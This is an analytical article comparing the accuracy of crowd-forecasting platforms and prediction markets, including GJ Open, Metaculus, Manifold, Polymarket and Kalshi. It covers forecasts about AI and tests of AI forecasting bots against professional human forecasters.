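The market beat the simple mean of the poll forecasts in both seasons. But Atanasov et al. (2017) reported that team polls beat the market once the researchers favoured recent forecasts, gave more weight to people with good records and recalibrated the result. The polls' advantage was greatest at the start of long questions. The teams had up to 15 members, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*.

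The winning poll in this experiment had teams and a statistical algorithm, though people often cite the result as a victory for polls in general. GJ Open publishes a mean of recent forecasts, which is closer to the version that lost.

*Crowd Prediction Systems* used data from the project's fourth season to test whether the choice of people matters more than the choice of system. It compared the project's elite forecasters, called Superforecasters, with ordinary forecasters. The market and team poll had 122 and 139 Superforecasters, respectively, compared with 404 and 430 ordinary forecasters. Both markets used an automated market maker. The table gives average Brier scores on the 0–2 scale for 136 questions.

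| System | Larger, ordinary crowd | Small, elite crowd |
|---|---|---|
| Market | 0.215 | 0.173 |
| Team poll, full algorithm | 0.203 | 0.156 |
| Team poll, simple mean | 0.228 | 0.166 |

The elite crowds' scores were about 21% better, a difference far too large to be chance. The difference between polls and markets could have been chance (p = 0.13). Even a simple mean of the elite forecasts beat the full algorithm applied to more than 400 ordinary forecasters. The simple mean of just two elite teams, or 24 to 28 people, still scored 0.176.

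The elite crowds were better at telling apart the events that would happen and those that wouldn't, giving the two groups more widely separated probabilities. They were not noticeably better calibrated, meaning that their 70% forecasts did not come true noticeably closer to 70% of the time. An algorithm can correct a crowd that is too cautious across the board, but it can't easily supply the knowledge needed to tell events apart. Extremizing improved the elite market's score from 0.173 to 0.161, almost closing the gap with the elite poll.

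Assignment to the two elite groups wasn't fully random, because returning Superforecasters chose their system and 85 of 107 chose the poll. This could have helped the poll a little.

Evidence from Metaculus seems to point the other way. In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee compared the whole crowd with small groups of its best forecasters. According to Halawi and colleagues, the whole crowd consistently beat the top 5, the top 10 and so on up to the top 30. But Metaculus's whole crowd includes its best forecasters, whereas the Good Judgment Project had moved its best people out of the ordinary crowd. The project's elite groups were also larger, and those in the poll could share information. Adding ordinary forecasters to a handful of excellent ones may well help, even if ordinary forecasters alone do worse.

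Polls were also better than markets at identifying skilled forecasters. Among ordinary forecasters, the correlation between a person's rank in one season and the next was 0.38 in polls and 0.20 in markets, where one large bet can determine a trader's rank for the season. But the best traders did as well as the best poll forecasters when both groups forecast in the same elite poll.

Two Good Judgment executives, Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, describe another result from the fourth season, in which the company's chief data scientist at the time found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between a market of Superforecasters and an algorithm called "all surveys logit". In the previous season, that algorithm had combined forecasts from ordinary members and Superforecasters, on polls that the two executives call similar to GJ Open. This is the most favourable evidence for a large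 mixed crowd, but the crowd included Superforecasters and the algorithm was more elaborate than GJ Open's mean. There were also so few questions that a real difference could have gone undetected.

The same algorithm was 34.7% more accurate than the US intelligence community's internal prediction market on 139 questions in 2013–14. People often describe this result as Superforecasters beating analysts with access to classified information, and Atanasov and colleagues also credit elite forecasters. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler say there is no direct comparison of those two groups, and admit that imprecise language on Good Judgment's website added to the confusion.

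### Why each site's average score is a poor guide

Halawi and colleagues calculated the crowd's average Brier score on five platforms, using the 0–1 version and questions published from June 2023 onwards. Metaculus scored 0.104, Polymarket 0.127, GJ Open 0.157, Manifold 0.200 and INFER 0.310. These scores don't reliably rank the platforms, mainly because each platform had different questions, but also because INFER's score is based on only four questions and GJ Open's on 38.

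Easy questions improve a site's average score just as they improve a single forecaster's. Someone who puts 15% on events that each have a 5% chance overestimates them all but scores about 0.06, while someone who correctly puts 50% on fair coin tosses scores 0.25. A site that asks about many unlikely events will therefore look more accurate than one that asks about close elections, regardless of its members' skill.

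The time of scoring matters too. For questions that had resolved by mid-March 2023, Metaculus's Community Prediction had an average score of 0.126 over the questions' whole lives and 0.092 at resolution. The treatment of multiple-choice answers also changes the result. The elite poll scored 0.156 on a version of the Brier score that gives partial credit for near misses on ordered answers, and 0.18 on the ordinary version.

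### Platforms tested on the same questions

A fair comparison needs the same questions over the same period. Metaculus and Manifold can be compared this way because a bot copied questions from Metaculus to Manifold. A Metaculus employee compared the crowds on 64 of these questions and found average Brier scores (0–1 version) of 0.084 for Metaculus and 0.107 for Manifold. Metaculus did better on 48 of the 64. The difference was statistically significant, but many of the questions were about the war in Ukraine, so one surprise could have affected several at once. The bot's operator had also chosen the questions by personal preference, and they had far more forecasters on Metaculus than on Manifold. The result is good evidence that a poll with many forecasters is more accurate than a play-money market with few, but weaker evidence about polls and markets in general.

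Good Judgment has published its own test of its Superforecasters against Polymarket, whose chief executive had called it "the most accurate thing we have as mankind right now". Karvetski, in *Testing Polymarket's "Most Accurate" Claim*, compared the two on 25 meetings of the US, European, British and Japanese central banks, each of which could raise, hold or cut interest rates. The Superforecasters did better, with an average Brier score of 0.102 against Polymarket's 0.126. Karvetski doesn't say which version of the score this is, but the usual one for three outcomes runs from 0 to 2. The Superforecasters also did better on 76% of the 1,756 daily forecasts.

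Karvetski works for Good Judgment, which already advertised a strong record on interest rates. The sample is effectively 25 meetings, because the daily forecasts for each meeting change little from one day to the next. The forecasts came from the paid panel, so the test doesn't directly measure GJ Open's accuracy.

The columnist Aaron Brown revisited the comparison for Bloomberg, in an article republished by Advisor Perspectives. Brown calculated that someone who used the Superforecasters' probabilities to trade on Polymarket would have made $477 on 6,393 one-dollar bets. But the best forecast was a blend that gave the Superforecasters 60% of the weight and Polymarket 40%. If Brown chose those weights using the same meetings, the blend was bound to do at least as well as either forecast alone, because the options included putting all the weight on one of them. The size of Polymarket's share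 is more informative, because a weight as high as 40% suggests that its traders knew things the panel didn't.

An older study supports this. *Are markets more accurate than polls?* (Dana, Atanasov and colleagues, 2019) found that combining people's stated probabilities with market prices was significantly more accurate than using the prices alone.

Brown also found both sources too cautious at the extremes. Events forecast below 20% almost never happened, and those forecast above 80% almost always did. Extremizing would probably have improved both sets of forecasts, at least on these meetings.

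Kalshi's economic markets have had a more independent test. *Kalshi and the Rise of Macro Markets* (Diercks, Katz and Wright, 2026), a paper published by the Federal Reserve, compared them with established surveys and financial-market forecasts. The Capital Spectator's *New Research Highlights Value Of Forecasts From Betting Markets* quotes the paper's conclusion that Kalshi's accuracy was "comparable" to that of the Survey of Market Expectations and the Bloomberg consensus. According to Brown, Kalshi beat the Bloomberg consensus on consumer prices. Kalshi also gives a probability for each possible outcome throughout the day, while a survey often gives one central estimate. A second study, of Polymarket's markets on company earnings, was also favourable, according to the Capital Spectator. Economic data and earnings are a small part of what these exchanges list, so neither result is much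 evidence of how accurate their prices are on wars or elections.

The early evidence on INFER's accuracy is more limited. CSET's *Crowd outperforms projections from historical data in early results*, written when INFER was still called Foretell, compared the crowd's forecasts with projections from past trends on 16 questions. The crowd's average error was 0.34 and the projections' was 0.56, on a standardised scale. The crowd did better on only half of the questions, so its lower average error was due in large part to how far it beat the projections on those.

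### How accurate GJ Open's crowd is likely to be

No published study appears to have tested GJ Open's public crowd against Metaculus or a prediction market on the same questions. The closest comparison uses the Good Judgment Project's ordinary forecasters. The simple mean of their forecasts scored 0.228, compared with 0.215 for a market of similar people and 0.156 for the elite poll's full algorithm.

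GJ Open might do better than that simple mean because it drops old forecasts. But it might do worse because it takes anyone, while the project's forecasters had university degrees, about an hour of training, teammates and a $250 gift certificate for making at least 25 forecasts. A reasonable guess is that GJ Open's crowd is about as accurate as a play-money market with a similar number of active members, and clearly less accurate than the paid panel. Copying a few dozen of its questions to Manifold, as the bot did with Metaculus's, would be an easy way to check the comparison with a play-money market.

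## Questions about AI, and AI systems as forecasters

In March 2026 Good Judgment Open had 14 challenges, one of them about AI. Metaculus has an AI category, which includes a question on the arrival of general AI that opened in 2020 and can stay open until 2199. GJ Open is useful mainly for forecasts of what AI companies and products will do over the next year or so. Anyone who wants a crowd forecast on general AI or an AI catastrophe has to look elsewhere, usually to Metaculus. AI systems now make forecasts too, and by summer 2026 the best were roughly level with Metaculus's professional forecasters.

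### What each platform asks about AI

GJ Open's AI challenge, *Artificial Intelligence in 2026 and Beyond*, runs until February 2027 and covers regulation, investment and AI's effects on the economy. Members often forecast which company will lead a ranking. In February 2026, GJ Open opened a question, posed by Roche, on which company's language model would top the Arena leaderboard on May 29. Arena ranks models by the votes of people who compare their answers. An early crowd forecast gave Anthropic a 34% chance, Google 29.5% and xAI 22%.

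All five answers to that question had been at 20% a day earlier. On another new question, about who would lead the benchmark Humanity's Last Exam in December 2026, Good Judgment Open showed 16.67% for each of six answers. The site apparently displays an even split until somebody forecasts, which a reader could easily mistake for the forecast of an undecided crowd.

Members also forecast the 2025 ARC Prize, a contest for AI systems on abstract puzzles. The final crowd forecast on Good Judgment Open gave OpenAI 29% and "another organization", the correct answer, 28%. Its Brier score works out at 0.65 on the 0–2 scale, only modestly better than the 0.86 for an even split among the seven answers.

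Besides companies and benchmarks, Metaculus covers law, the chip trade and human extinction. In June 2026 its members gave an 85% chance that the United States would pass a law before 2030 requiring cybersecurity around AI models, and a 90% chance that a Chinese firm would make a large order of domestic AI chips before 2027. They thought that if a global catastrophe occurs, there is a 25% chance that a failure of AI will be the cause. Metaculus also has a series about the world five years after general AI arrives, with questions on employment, inequality and whether humans will be extinct, which members gave a 1% chance.

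INFER's AI questions mostly concerned competition with China, including over chips. When the site was still called Foretell, CSET designed it around a method for breaking broad scenarios into measurable indicators. Nobody can score a forecast that technological rivalry between the United States and China will get worse, so analysts list trends that would accompany it and choose a statistic for each, such as trade in a certain product or the number of joint research papers. The crowd forecasts the statistics, and the analysts compare its forecasts with projections from past data. If several indicators are likely to depart from their past trends in the direction the scenario implies, the scenario looks more likely. The method's weak point is that it relies on the analysts' judgment to link the statistics to the scenario, however accurate the crowd is.

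In 2021, the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt commissioned a contest on AI benchmarks, which Hypermind hosted. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition math problems, to reach about 13% by June 2022, but it reached about 50%. It is unclear whether Hypermind's AI contests have a current successor.

On Manifold, one user-written list for 2026 included predictions about Anthropic's stock market debut and about whether the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever would spend more than 30 minutes on a podcast.

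Polymarket and Kalshi list contracts on which company will have the top-ranked model at the end of a month, often according to the same Arena leaderboard that GJ Open uses. They also list contracts on whether a company will release a model by a given date, which its staff may know in advance. In February 2026 Wired reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on prediction markets. OpenAI did not say which contracts the employee had traded, so the trades may not have involved release dates.

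### Why Metaculus goes further ahead

Metaculus has more long-range questions than GJ Open, partly because its members propose them. GJ Open's staff and sponsors usually want answers within a year, whereas a Metaculus member can draft a question about 2050. Members can also enter a probability distribution over dates or quantities, so they can ask when something will happen without choosing a deadline.

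The general-AI question uses both features. Metaculus defines general AI as a single software system that can do four things, and a Manifold market that copies the question uses the same criteria:

- It reliably passes a two-hour Turing test by text, images and audio, with judges who have instructions to ask difficult questions.
- It controls a robot that assembles a detailed model car from instructions written for people.
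- It answers at least 75% of the questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a large exam-style test, and averages at least 90%.
- It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark, on the first attempt.

In early December 2026, the median forecast from about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus's general-AI question was April 15, 2030. Earlier in the second half of the year, the median was November 8, 2030, with a quarter of the probability before March 26, 2028 and a quarter after October 2036. The table shows that earlier forecast in other formats. The figures for the bins and the contract are approximate because they assume that the probability is spread evenly between the published dates.

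| Format | Forecast | What the format leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Date distribution (Metaculus) | 25% by March 2028, 50% by November 2030, 75% by October 2036 | Very little |
| Answer bins (GJ Open's usual format) | 42% before 2030, 26% in 2030–2034, 32% in 2035 or later | Differences within each bin |
| Yes/no contract on "before 2030" | 42 cents | When it will happen if it doesn't happen by then |

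With bins, someone who expects general AI in 2027 and someone who expects it in 2029 can enter the same forecast and get the same score. The last bin covers both 2036 and 2136. Good Judgment Open had the same problem with a question on how far OpenAI would lead Anthropic in adoption by US businesses in April 2026. Nine of the ten answers divided up OpenAI's possible lead, mostly in steps of five percentage points, and the tenth covered an Anthropic lead of any size. The crowd's probability for that tenth answer had risen 9.5 points in a month, but the forecast didn't show whether the crowd expected a narrow lead or a wide one.

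A contract on whether general AI will arrive before 2030 discards even more information about when forecasters expect it. Two crowds could both price the contract at 42 cents, even if one thinks that general AI will almost certainly arrive by 2032 if it misses the deadline and the other thinks it would then take a century. An exchange could recover most of the distribution by listing a contract for every year, but each contract would need its own traders, who would have to tie up money for years. A "before 2030" question would also have the early-resolution flaw on a poll that used GJ Open's 2021 scoring rule.

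Even when two sites both collect full distributions, their headline figures can differ because they summarise them differently. Manifold's copy of the question had an expected year of 2036 in April 2026, when only 23 people had traded on it. That figure is a mean, and a small probability of very late dates can pull a mean well past the median. Metaculus's distribution is skewed towards late dates in this way, with its upper quartile six years after the median and its lower quartile less than three years before. Manifold's traders may therefore have had much the same beliefs as Metaculus's members.

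### How far to trust the distant forecasts

Forecasters disagree about whether the four criteria describe general AI. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the probability of "yes" was 76%, but only seven people had traded, so this is weak evidence. The market's creator worried, reasonably, that a rigid system unable to develop new abilities for itself might qualify. The criteria could also be too strict, because a system that could do every office job but couldn't assemble a model car would fail, though it would transform the economy.

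Details like these can change what people forecast. Metaculus has a second question on "weakly general" AI, with easier criteria that include the video game *Montezuma's Revenge*. On the Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet 500 mana on No because of the video game and the requirement for a single unified system. Another wouldn't bet because the market's creator had left the decision to "industry experts", whom this trader considered biased. The price at the time, 29%, partly reflected doubt about the rules rather than about AI.

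Feedback is also slow. In December 2024, the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was December 11, 2026. By the second half of 2026, it had moved to September 2027. The original forecast could still have been sound, since half of all events should happen after their median dates, and its upper quartile was in October 2029. Forecasters have therefore learned very little in two years about how well they predict this. The incentives are even worse for the extinction question, because no one would be alive to receive points for correctly predicting extinction.

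Metaculus's median forecast for general AI has also shifted. It was April 2030 in early 2025, February 2033 in June 2026, and April 2030 again by December. Because the median moved by nearly three years in six months, the range between the quartiles is better to quote.

People interested in AI are also more likely to answer questions about it, and they read the same things. Members list a November 2026 forecast by the AI Futures Project, a research group that expects an intelligence explosion in 2027, among the factors that bring the date forward. So some of the 1,900 forecasts are partly copies of other people's forecasts. The more exotic questions have small crowds, such as the 35 Metaculus forecasters on economic growth five years after general AI.

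### Bots against Metaculus's professionals

In June 2026, Metaculus members put the chance that an AI system would beat a team of professional forecasters in a tournament before 2030 at 98%. Metaculus runs such a contest itself, called *FutureEval*, in which developers' bots compete for $175,000 a year in prizes and ten Pro Forecasters answer some of the same questions.

In spring 2026 the Pros answered 99 of the bots' 297 scored questions, and Metaculus hid their forecasts from the bots. Metaculus formed a team of the ten best bots based on their results on the other questions, so a bot couldn't join the team through luck on the 99. It then took the median of each team's forecasts on yes-or-no questions and compared the teams with a head-to-head score, which works like a Peer score with only two participants. Negative scores mean the Pros did better. The table combines figures from Metaculus'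 *FutureEval Spring Results* and from Wilson, who published the summer results.

| Season | Bot team's score per question | 95% confidence interval or p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | p = 0.935 |

On yes-or-no questions, a score of −20 means the Pros typically gave about 22% more probability to what happened (60% instead of 49%, for example). At −0.26 they gave 0.3% more. The p-value means that two equally good teams would differ by at least this much about 94% of the time. A real gap of a few points could easily go undetected with this many questions, so the result doesn't prove the teams are equal. But a gap as large as the one in 2025 would almost certainly have shown up.

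In spring the Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots tended to win by larger margins. Individual Pros were also still ahead of individual bots, taking nine of the top ten places on a combined leaderboard in spring and six in summer, including the first four. Adding more bots didn't help. A team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08, a result that resembles the earlier finding that small elite crowds beat large ordinary ones.

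A bot's accuracy depends a good deal on the engineering around its model. Metaculus enters its own simple bots, which all use one prompt, and in spring, for the first time, none of them reached the top ten. The winner, GreeneiBot2, ran several news searches in parallel, used more than one model and combined repeated forecasts. A probability from an ordinary chatbot is unlikely to be as accurate as the winning bots' forecasts.

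### The Metaculus Cup and ForecastBench

Bots also compete with the public in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal tournament. Metaculus reported that one of its simple bots came 33rd of 1,130 in spring 2026, in the top 3%. But the bot also came 33rd among the only 54 entrants who had answered more than three-quarters of the questions. The Cup ranks entrants by total score, so a bot that never skips a question finishes above many people who drop out.

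More capable bots did much better. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that a bot from the company Preseen finished third in the same cup. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer cup, including first, though the contest was not over. De Neufville works with Preseen, but had argued a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. De Neufville's view changed partly because of how much research a bot can do. For one question, Preseen's bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. De Neufville still compared these tournaments to exhibition matches.

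In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result from a different test. ForecastBench generates half of its questions from data series such as share prices and takes the rest from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative, with none from GJ Open. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, was statistically indistinguishable from the Superforecasters overall. It also ranked above their median forecast on the questions from the four platforms, which no AI system had done before. This was about four months earlier than the November 2026 date for parity extrapolated from the institute's 2025 figures.

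Good Judgment, whose business depends on the Superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast*. The Superforecasters had last answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024, working mostly alone and rarely updating their forecasts. The institute compared them with the AI systems of 2026 by using a statistical adjustment, which it lists among its caveats, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Good Judgment also pointed out that forecasts from an older model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. A system that copies accurate market prices will look like a good forecaster, but it has no prices to copy when a question has no market.

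These objections to ForecastBench are serious, but they apply less to FutureEval, where humans and bots answered the same questions in the same season. Good Judgment cited Metaculus's finding that its Pros led the bots "by a large margin". That was true up to mid-2025, but not in either 2026 season. Good Judgment's best remaining argument is that the Superforecasters work as a team and may be better than Metaculus's Pros. Its *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* describes an open invitation to the leading AI companies to test this in a live contest, which none had accepted.

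None of these tests included GJ Open's public crowd. On Metaculus's leaderboard in May 2026, AI models scored close to the Community Prediction. GJ Open's crowd seems likely to be less accurate than the paid panel. If it is, the best bots are probably at least as accurate as the crowd on short-range questions.

### Rules on bots

Metaculus has the clearest rules on AI. According to Metaculus (2025), bots can't win tournament prizes unless a contest's rules allow it, and people may use AI tools as long as the forecasts they submit reflect their own decisions. The second rule would be hard to enforce, because a forecast of 73% looks the same whether a person or an AI chose it.

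Bots traded on Manifold in 2024, and the site charged them fees. Polymarket and Kalshi both offer APIs for automated trading. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) reports a claim by the founder of one AI forecasting company that its system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believed the claim, but people whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about their results.

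It is unclear what Hypermind's rules on bots are, or whether GJ Open permits bots at all. GJ Open's policy matters even without cash prizes, because a member who quietly submitted a good bot's forecasts could build the record needed to become a Superforecaster.
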